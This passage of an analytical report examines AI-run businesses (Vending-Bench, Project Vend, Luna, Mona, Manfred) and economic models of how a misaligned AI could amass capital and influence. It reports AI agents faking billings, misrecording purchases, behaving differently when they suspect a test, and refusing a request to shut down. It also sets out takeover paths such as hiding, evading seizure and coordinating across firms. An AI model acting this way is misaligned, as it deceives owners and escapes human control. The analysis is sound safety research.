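Vending-Bench doesn't simulate tax inspectors or banks that ask who the beneficial owner is. Neither a supplier that discovers a lie nor a rival of the cartel can go to court. Andon also doesn't list the machine's reputation among the things that affect its sales, so refusing refunds looks more profitable than it would be for a business whose customers can post reviews or complain to their card company. The simulations therefore test the second step without the people who might stop an AI at the fifth.

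The businesses are also small and simple. Newer tests cover a supermarket or a group of online shops, and *AutoVend* (2026) examines how an AI performs at different scales of operation. It also notes that a final balance is little help in explaining why an AI succeeded or failed. But all these tests are about retail, and none involves lending to a city or keeping a hospital as a client for ten years.

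Another difficulty is that the AI may realise it is being tested. Manthorpe reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026, described a more extreme case. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

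Suspecting that it was in a simulation lowered Fable 5.2's score, so a test can understate what a model could earn in a real market. A suspicious model might also lie more freely because it thinks the supplier doesn't exist, or behave well because it thinks researchers are reading its emails. A misaligned AI with something to hide would have good reason to behave well.

To test Claude in a real market, Anthropic had it run a small shop in its office. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One billed strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done, and almost all chose to stay idle for most of the time. Three days is a short time to find a first customer, but Vending-Bench never requires an AI to find one, because its formula sends customers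 to the machine every day.

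## Real businesses and money run by AI systems

Since 2025, a few companies have given AI systems real money and let them look for real customers, first with an office fridge and later with a shop and a café. Each time, the AI controlled more than before, or at least its owners claimed it did.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic wrote that it did the project partly because more capable AIs may eventually have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

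In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose what to stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging program. But its email tool could not reach the outside world, and Andon's employees filled the fridge and posed as the wholesalers that Claude emailed.

The shop lost money, largely because Claude was too obliging. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up the cost, and it gave discount codes to people who argued. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when staff were 99 percent of the customers. Claude agreed and announced an end to the codes, but was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it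 told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

At the end of March 2025, Claude had a breakdown much like those in the early simulations. It described a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist, said it had signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered only after it invented a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the breakdown.

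The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared and that the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claude better tools, which let it see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. A rule requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before making an offer also helped a great deal. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

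Anthropic also appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two AIs sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, which is a problem for any company that hopes to use one AI to supervise another.

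Neither AI knew the law well enough to trade alone. An engineer proposed a contract that would fix the price of onions for January, and both AIs were ready to go ahead until a human told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who had a machine in their newsroom, talked the AI into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

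The customers were Anthropic employees who had begun to tire of pushing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. Claude still could not pay suppliers, so a human checked every purchase.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the vending machine much better than AI. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a newer agent, Vendo. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel paper. But it lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the journalists' conference.

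Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human, which briefly surprised Petersson. This is weak evidence about how Vendo would respond to the same request from its owners, because a human shopkeeper would also refuse if a customer told him to resign.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon next gave an AI a physical shop to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop came with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The AI, Luna, runs on Claude. It designed the logo, chose the stock, set the prices, interviewed candidates and hired two employees. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone,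 paid them and left a review.

Humans did the parts that needed a legal person. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders signed the lease and helped with the permits. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that this legally required a human. Andon Labs employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and if Luna cancels a shift, Andon's staff sort out the wages. Luna cannot legally own anything, but the shop's website advertises Andon Market as an "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner".

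The early publicity was also wrong about profits. In late April Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) called Luna "reportedly profitable", but Bloomberg's figures, as bzh.life relays them, showed a loss of about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report. That is roughly $130 a day. A little over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Andon also had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of Claude, as much as the shop took in. Cheaper AI would not have made the shop profitable, because five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the revenue.

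Luna's pricing probably contributed. The shop charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and an employee said many of its products came from Amazon, where customers could presumably buy them too. But the founders never expected the shop to make much money, and they say they want to learn what an AI manager can and can't do. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon.

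Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with a policy on lateness, but the handbook was no longer in its memory, and it acted only after people at Andon reminded it. It then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

The same employee had once asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. An AI manager like this can send messages and threaten dismissal, but it can't physically stop an employee from leaving. Luna struggled to get one of its two employees to arrive on time, whereas in Tegmark's story thousands of people carry out an AI's plans without much trouble.

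Andon also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. Petersson likes Luna's kindness to staff but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Vending-Bench's September results don't fit that pattern neatly, since the model that earned the most never lied.

### A café in Stockholm

Mona, the AI that manages Andon's café in Stockholm, did even more of the official paperwork. Mona is based on Google's Gemini, and the café opened in April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. Mona also filed the forms for food licensing and tax registration, according to Business Today. Although Mona can file the forms,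 a human or a company has to hold the licence and be responsible for what happens in the kitchen.

The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, which Petersson presents as a success for a business with no human decision-makers. The result suggests that an AI-run workplace can satisfy a demanding regulator, at least with Andon's staff available to help, but labour inspections don't assess how well a café sells coffee.

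Mona was bad at ordering supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon's own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The baristas put the strangest items on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

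An Andon employee blamed Mona's limited memory. Once an old order no longer fits in the text the model can read at once, Mona forgets placing it. That is a natural explanation for buying too many napkins, though it probably wasn't what went wrong in the first vending simulations.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of just over $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. Andon hoped setup costs explained the losses. But the café was still unprofitable in November, when Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the café's sales.

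One of Mona's decisions may have made this worse. In the summer it stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. By November the only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report that relays a barista's account. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left. Mona could count the discarded pastries but not the customers who would never come back, which makes this a small example of Christiano's worry about AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure.

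There is no matching human-run business to compare either one with. Many small cafés fail under human managers, and Business Today's visitor walked past this one twice before finding the door. Andon also chose businesses that need physical work such as baking, carrying and cleaning, which suits an AI poorly. Petersson thinks AI does best in simple operations. In June he guessed that AI was two years from running something like Walmart and five from running health care, and he named regulation and unexpected physical problems as the main obstacles.

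A software company like Quillback would make better use of an AI's strengths. The Bottleneck Labs trial allowed software businesses but was very short, so there is still no fair test that gives an AI months to find customers and compares its business with a human-run rival.

### Manfred's company

Luna and Mona work for a company that humans set up, but Manfred supposedly set up its own. ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had formed a company without being directly told to. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a crypto industry blog post from BlockEden.xyz, lists the other claimed steps: obtaining a tax number within seconds, opening an insured US bank account in the company's name, and setting up a wallet that could hold more than 30 digital assets.

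An outsider can check only some of this. Anyone can look up Aineko LLC in Ohio's public company register, but tax numbers and bank accounts are private, so the only evidence for those is ClawBank's word. The registration shows that the company exists, but not whether an AI decided to form it or a human asked for it. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* refers, with suitable caution, to a "claimed corporate formation".

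Justice Conder built ClawBank through his firm, Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio. Claw Times quotes him as telling the news site CoinDesk that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before.

None of these accounts identifies the human named on the forms, though the tax office and the bank would both have required one. Ohio also requires a registered agent with an address in the state, as Stripe's *How to start an LLC in Ohio* explains. BlockEden.xyz writes that Manfred supplied the identification that US banking law requires, but an AI has no driving licence of its own. Conder is the obvious candidate for the human on the forms, although someone else may have signed.

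The order of events is also unclear. According to JBizNews, Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the Ohio registration. If that is right, the first account belonged to a human or to another company.

ClawBank said that Manfred would begin trading cryptocurrency by the end of May. There is no verified figure for its earnings since then. The announcement had commercial value for ClawBank, which said in the same post that its customers' agents could now launch registered companies too. Despite a post on Manfred's X account saying "I do not need permission to exist," Ohio can cancel Aineko LLC's registration and the bank can close its account.

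### Accounts and cards for agents

What ClawBank presented as a historic first is becoming an ordinary commercial service. Crawford (2026), in *Form Your LLC in Claude*, describes how Claude registered a Delaware LLC, applied for a tax number, opened a bank account, issued a card and sent an invoice, all in one conversation. Crawford wrote this for Meow, the company that sells the service. (The invoice went to a friend who had agreed to receive it, so it wasn't a first sale.)

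Claude could not pass the identity check. It asked who the beneficial owner was, and Crawford then used a phone to send a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie to Plaid, a verification service. Claude received only a token confirming the result. Meow's partner bank reviewed the application before opening the account. The bank may look more closely at a company with an unusual ownership structure, such as one of Bayern's loops.

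Outgoing payments stay off until the account holder turns them on, and the holder can cap each payment and each day's total. Crawford's card had a limit of $5,000 a month. The holder can also withdraw the agent's authority with one click. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends that the human's company own all of the agent's LLC and collect its revenue. If the human closes the LLC, its bank account closes and its card stops working.

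The owner, the bank or a court could take the money from a misaligned AI with such an account. But the strict limits are only defaults, and the owner can change them. They would have protected Dana in Quillback's first month. After a profitable year she would probably have loosened them, since approving every payment is tedious and the AI had given her no reason to worry.

Liability gives an owner some reason to keep checking what an AI does, since the law attributes its acts to the people or companies behind it. According to Mondaq, if an agent sends funds through a firm under sanctions, regulators will look for somebody to hold responsible, even if nobody foresaw the payment.

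A crypto wallet can work without any of these controls. Anyone who knows its private key, a long secret number, can move the money. If only the AI knew the key, the owner could not take the money back. If the owner kept a copy, either of them could empty the wallet before the other did. A court might still be able to reach some of the money, because the companies that issue the main dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer with that power, but an exchange can freeze any bitcoin it holds for a customer.

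### Truth Terminal, and who made the money

An AI called Truth Terminal became associated with far more money than any of these agents but controlled almost none of it. Andy Ayrey, its developer in New Zealand, gave it an account on X, where it became known for crude jokes and an invented religion. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on one of the AI's jokes. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, and people sent large amounts of it to the wallet linked to the account.

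Within weeks the total supply of the coin was worth more than $1 billion on paper, and newspapers wrote about the first AI millionaire. The coin later lost more than 90 percent of its value. Even at the peak, a large holder could not have sold everything at the quoted price, because selling that much would have driven the price down. Ayrey controlled the wallet and later set up an organisation to look after the assets. Truth Terminal had no legal claim to them, just as Luna has none to Andon Market.

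People bought the coin because an AI was talking about it and they expected others to buy it too. Andon Market also uses the novelty of AI to attract customers. Its website advertises a front-page story in the New York Times, yet the shop has taken in little. As AI-run shops become common, the novelty will fade and they will have to rely on ordinary sales. Novelty is also no use to a misaligned AI that wants to hide. Truth Terminal does suggest that an AI could raise starting capital without theft by being entertaining, if it didn't mind everyone knowing it was an AI.

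According to public reports, the AI agents that acted without authorisation in 2026 mostly broke into or out of computer systems, and none is known to have built a company or a fortune.

Humans gave the AIs in these businesses two kinds of help. Signing a lease or taking a selfie for an identity check takes a few minutes and no knowledge of the business, so a paid front could do it as well as a founder. The other kind came from people who understood the business and noticed a mistake, as when Andon's staff reminded Luna of its handbook or an Anthropic employee stopped the onion contract. A more capable AI would still need someone to sign documents, but it would need less correction, so its owners would have fewer occasions to look closely at what it was doing.

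## Economic models: how fast an AI's capital could grow

Most of the businesses that AI systems have run so far have lost money. If a later AI ran a profitable company and reinvested everything it earned, its share of the world's wealth would depend on how much faster its capital grew than everyone else's.

### The basic calculation

Let *s*₀ be the AI's starting share of world wealth, *r* the return it earns each year and *g* the yearly growth of world wealth. After *t* years its share is about

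*s* = *s*₀ × ((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*

as long as the share stays small. If *r* equals *g*, the share never changes, however many dollars the AI has.

In a world with $500 trillion of wealth, a fund of $100 billion would start with a 0.02 percent share. If the fund earns 50 percent a year while world wealth grows by 5 percent, its share grows by a factor of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, every year. To reach 10 percent, the share has to grow 500-fold, which takes ln 500/ln 1.43, or about 17 years. These numbers are only illustrations, and owning 10 percent of the world's wealth would not by itself let an AI rule the world.

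The state might also seize the fund. If the chance of this is 5 percent a year, the fund has about a 41 percent chance (0.95^17.4) of lasting the 17.4 years it needs.

| Starting fund | Yearly return | Years to reach 10% of world wealth | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 17 | 41% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 30 | 21% |
| $100,000 | 50% | 56 | 6% |
| $100 billion | 100% | just under 10 | 61% |
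| $100 billion | 10% | 134 | 0.1% |

The $100,000 in the third row is what Luna received to open its shop in San Francisco. Starting with a hundredth of the money adds only 13 years, but cutting the return from 50 to 10 percent adds more than a century. So sustaining a 50 percent return matters much more than the amount an AI starts with.

A constant 5 percent risk is also a simplification, because the state's reasons for seizing the fund or leaving it alone would change as the fund grew.

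### Why high returns don't last

The formula stops working as the fund gets large. When the fund in the first row reaches 10 percent of world wealth, it has about $117 trillion and needs to earn another $58 trillion the next year, which is all of that year's 5 percent growth in world wealth. Everyone else together would gain nothing that year and would get poorer after that. The fund could keep growing at this rate only by making world wealth grow faster or taking wealth from other owners.

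Returns would probably fall long before then, partly because large trades move prices. Suppose an AI works out that a company trading at $800 million is really worth $1 billion. If it buys a few shares, it makes 25 percent. If it tries to buy the whole company, the sellers notice the demand and ask for more, and at an average price of $950 million it makes about 5 percent. Some successful hedge funds turn away new investors for this reason.

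Good investments also run out. Tegmark's fictional Omega Team ran short of Mechanical Turk jobs on its first weekend. A fund with $1 billion can invest in only its 20 best ideas, but a fund with $100 billion has to invest in its thousandth best idea as well, or put more money into each business than the business can use.

Suppose the $100 billion fund earns 50 percent a year until it reaches $1 trillion, 20 percent until it reaches $10 trillion, and 8 percent after that. It reaches $10 trillion after about 18 years, when it owns 0.8 percent of world wealth, and needs another 89 years to own 10 percent. Even if the return stayed at 50 percent, a 25 percent tax on each year's gains would lengthen the original 17 years to 23.

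Rivals can use AI as well. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays an argument about human inequality in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers. They all earn the same return, so their shares of total wealth stay fixed. A misaligned AI with no better advice than its competitors would not increase its share either.

Equal returns don't guarantee equal growth, though, because humans spend some of their wealth on living. If everyone earns 8 percent a year but humans spend 3 percentage points of that, the wealth of an AI that reinvests all its earnings grows by nearly 3 percent a year relative to theirs. At that rate, the $100 billion fund would take about 220 years to reach 10 percent. To get there within a few decades, an AI would need some advantage beyond saving more, and one that its competitors couldn't copy.

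### Whether one company could keep its rivals out

The most plausible source of such an advantage is a monopoly on AI. Some economists and lawyers think the AI industry is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. This can happen when upfront costs are high and each additional sale costs little. Training a leading AI model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little.

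The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural network effects scaling and market structure in artificial intelligence* reports that the computing power used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year over 15 years. Good training data and skilled researchers are also scarce, so the market could "tip" towards monopoly. Carvalho describes how such a monopoly might spread to other industries. In his scenario, governments that want growth give AI companies special, lenient rules, which help them buy other businesses until this "AI black hole" has absorbed much of the economy, including energy and logistics. He adds that this depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up.

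Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that catching up is easy. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the cost of the research needed to find the method. Goldstein and Salib accept this but note that OpenAI had research costs as well and that anyone can now use DeepSeek's method.

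They expect followers to stay close to the leader for two reasons. First, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost about $1.6 million four years later. Second, a model's performance improves only slowly as developers add computing power. If ten times as much computing power cut a model's errors by 10 percent, a competitor with a tenth of the leader's computing power would make only about 11 percent more errors.

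User data could in principle still protect the leader, because a popular product collects more data, which improves it and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less than it used to. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress by letting models practise on problems in virtual environments, where a program can check the answers. Engineers can build these environments without having many users.

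According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, but finds that even those firms are under heavy competitive pressure.

On present evidence, Goldstein and Salib have the better argument about AI models. But they deliberately leave out the markets for chips, cloud computing and electricity, so a company could fail to monopolise models and still control something that every AI developer needs. They also show that competitors have so far taken about six months to produce a nearly equivalent model. A six-month lead is too short to protect a fund that needs 17 years, but it could be enough if advanced AI made the economy grow extraordinarily fast,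 as some writers expect.

Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which competition leaves AI companies with very thin profit margins, but the companies have enormous revenues and are still "immensely powerful". A misaligned AI running such a company would accumulate capital slowly, but a great many customers might depend on the company.

### Many companies with one goal

Competition limits what any one company can earn, but it doesn't prevent several companies from pursuing the same goal. If a thousand AI-run firms with $100 million each share a goal, they have as much capital for it as a single $100 billion fund, but a competition authority that looked at each firm separately would see only small businesses.

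AI systems could share goals more easily than human managers do, because developers can run many copies of one model. Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the A-corp, note that a cluster of AIs "may share identical goals" but may equally have competing ones. Copies that work for different owners receive different instructions and have different memories, so they won't necessarily cooperate.

Arbel and colleagues think that having many AI-run companies offers protection. Companies that profit from trade have a reason to help stop any AI that threatens it, and the state can tax them all or confiscate the assets of one that misbehaves. This works if the companies have different goals. If most of them ran copies of a single misaligned model, the companies expected to report a plot might want it to succeed.

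The number of independent developers is therefore a better measure of safety than the number of companies that use AI. The OECD's figures are mildly reassuring by that measure, but less so if most businesses buy from the same two or three developers.

A thousand firms would still face most of the limits on returns. They would bid for the same shares and factories, so together they would move prices about as much as one large fund. They would be harder to seize, because a prosecutor who closed one firm might not know about the other 999.

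### An economy that doesn't need people

The scenarios so far involve an AI trying to get a larger share of an economy that grows at an ordinary rate. Some economists have asked how the economy would change if AIs took part in it as humans do.

Economics usually treats humans as agents who work and consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) proposed treating them symmetrically. In his framework, humans and AI agents both pursue goals, use up scarce resources and contribute to production, according to Darden Ideas to Action's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. A "machine-only" economy, in which AIs produce what other AIs need, is feasible in this framework. Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) discusses who owns the AI agents and describes a "Malthusian race", a reference to the economist Thomas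 Malthus's argument that populations grow until the food supply limits them.

*The economics of transformative AI*, a later talk by Korinek, says more bluntly that the economy could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines." A shortage of human labour now limits growth, and that limit would disappear if companies could build workers as they build machines.

Korinek's result removes one obstacle to an AI's growth, since an AI could keep investing after human customers had bought all they wanted. The result shows that such an economy could work, but gives little evidence about whether one AI would own it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still treat much about how AI agents would behave in markets as an open question.

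### Outgrowing everyone else

If AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output, and so on. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this feedback loop with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. This is the opposite of a fund whose returns fall as it gets bigger. (The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.)

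Under this equation, the largest economy would outgrow all the others, unless the others traded among themselves and together formed a larger one. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could outgrow it this way. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. A comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent.

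The leading country's harder problem is that others can copy its technology. Its companies would want to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and buyers could learn from what they bought. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent this copying.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded as others imitated them. But it adds that a rival could catch up in AI without catching up economically. A rival that builds an equally good model a year late still has to build the factories that the leader built during that year.

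#### From a country to a company

Forethought also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, so even buying $1 trillion of it a year would make little difference, and the company would need machines that build more machines.

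Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of such machines and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the machines double in number every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion, and has overtaken everyone else. But Forethought estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double at first. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that it now found faster doubling more plausible, if AI first went through a period of very rapid improvement in its own software. Overall, it concludes that a company could plausibly overtake everyone else but probably wouldn't.

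The LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* includes a plan that is more optimistic about the company's prospects. The company sells popular products to the rest of the world and spends the income on raw materials and labour for a robot economy. Once the robots can sustain and expand themselves, the company no longer needs that income.

The main objection in that discussion was that other firms would demand a share of the gains. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that make advanced chips. It could refuse a bad offer and wait six months to deal with the AI company's nearest competitor. Governments could also tax any factories on their territory. The plan's defender replied that the AI company might buy ASML, outbid it for its suppliers, hack it or bribe its staff. Hacking or bribery would give the police a reason to investigate while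 the company still needed its suppliers and factories.

A company has some advantages over a country. It can more easily make all its parts follow one plan, and it can turn down sales that would help its competitors. But a company depends on someone else's courts and army, while a country has its own. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its argument about countries. Its argument about companies holds only if the government doesn't step in, and Forethought acknowledges that the government would have strong security reasons to step in.

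The company in this scenario is also the world's leading AI developer. A misaligned AI could benefit if it gained control of that developer, perhaps because the staff had put it in charge of research. An AI that only ran Quillback would be one of the developer's customers, and its share would shrink along with everyone else's as the developer grew.

### Would human owners keep their share?

AIs as a group might accumulate wealth faster than humans without any single AI doing so. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that humans would lose their share of a fast-growing economy even if they owned all the capital at the start.

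The argument is that human investors could keep all the gains from doing business with independent AIs only by charging each AI the most it was willing to pay. That would require knowing what every deal was worth to the AI, which nobody knows in a period of rapid change. Medieval landlords could take nearly all of a farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield, but they did not know what a factory would earn on the same land. So the AIs keep a little of the value and reinvest it.

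If humans lose 1 percent of their share in every round of investment, they have 0.99^*n* of the economy after *n* rounds. They lose half of it after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The essay compares this with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the industrial revolution but lost its dominance to industrialists.

The calculation assumes that value leaks only from humans to AIs. If AIs also pay taxes, buy things from humans or make bad investments, some value flows back to humans. Suppose 1 percent of the human share leaks to AIs in each round and 3 percent of the AIs' share returns. The AIs' share then settles at 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. A government could change that figure a good deal through taxes, as long as it could still collect them.

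One person who replied to the essay questioned its historical comparison, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the families who remain noble, a small fraction of those who once lived on rents. Both can be right, since in the essay's forecast humans grow richer in absolute terms while their share shrinks.

Another reply was that humans would keep most of the capital if developers solved alignment. The analogy was an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of the industrialists and workers, fully devoted to enriching them. Human investors would then have advisers as clever as any misaligned AI. This reply is strong because much of the capital that humans lose to AIs is lost because they know less than the AIs they deal with. But it assumes that the main problem has been solved, and it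 helps little if most of the advisers are misaligned.

Someone else asked why a very powerful AI would tolerate capitalism when it could abolish human property rights. An AI that could do this would not need to accumulate capital, so the growth formula matters mainly for AIs that are too weak to break the rules openly. The essay predicts that the peaceful process will take decades or even centuries, and that humans' political power will outlast their economic power. Governments would therefore have time to respond.

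### Money the AI owns and money it manages

In these examples the AI owns the fund, but an AI would more often manage someone else's money, as Quillback's AI did. An ownerless firm would come closest to giving an AI capital of its own.

Managed capital can grow much faster than owned capital, because people can add to it. Suppose an AI's ownerless firm has $1 billion and earns 50 percent a year for several years, and investors then entrust it with another $99 billion. The AI now controls a $100 billion fund without spending the 13 years it would otherwise have needed to catch up with a fund that size. If it charges 20 percent of its clients' profits, the next year's 50 percent return earns it $9.9 billion in fees, and its own capital grows from $1 billion to $11.4 billion.

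However, the clients can take their money back. They may do so after a bad year, a rumour or a newspaper story about who really makes the decisions. If many of them leave at once, the fund has to sell investments quickly and at poor prices, and the losses lead more clients to leave. A state that distrusted the AI could warn the investors, or forbid pension funds to use AI managers without human supervision, and might not have to seize anything.

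The AI could ask clients to commit their money for ten years, or it could sell shares. A shareholder who wants to leave normally sells to another investor, and the company keeps the money it raised. Shares usually carry votes, but investors sometimes give them up. According to Michael West Media's *Merchants have become princes and threaten us all*, Elon Musk kept roughly 85 percent of the votes when the rocket company SpaceX sold shares to the public. People bought the shares anyway, and they would probably accept the same terms from an AI-run company if they expected it to make them rich.

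Managed money is also less useful to a misaligned AI than its own money. Clients expect returns, so the AI can't openly spend their capital on running more copies of itself, and it risks a lawsuit if it does so secretly. It can still choose which companies receive investment and, if the clients leave the voting to it, vote on how those companies are run. The AI's firm doesn't need the clients' permission to spend its fees.

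## Political theory: how wealth influences a state that keeps its armed forces

An AI whose company earns fees can spend some of them on politics, as human-run companies often do. The AI industry spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, so those elections give some idea of what the money buys.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbyists argue a company's case to legislators and officials. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that all three companies spent record amounts on lobbying between July and September. Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These are small sums for such firms. Nvidia was worth about $6 trillion, roughly 2.8 million times what it spent on lobbying that quarter. Even Apple spent only $3.1 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia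 spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. An AI with far less money than these companies could afford as many lobbyists as any of them.

Lobbying often fails, however. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that AI companies failed to persuade Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict access to its newest models. The government later lifted the limits, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times's reporting, but that doesn't show that lobbying was the reason. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that declared spending alone never shows that a decision changed.

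Most of the industry's campaign money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Of the two rival networks, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the spending of AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

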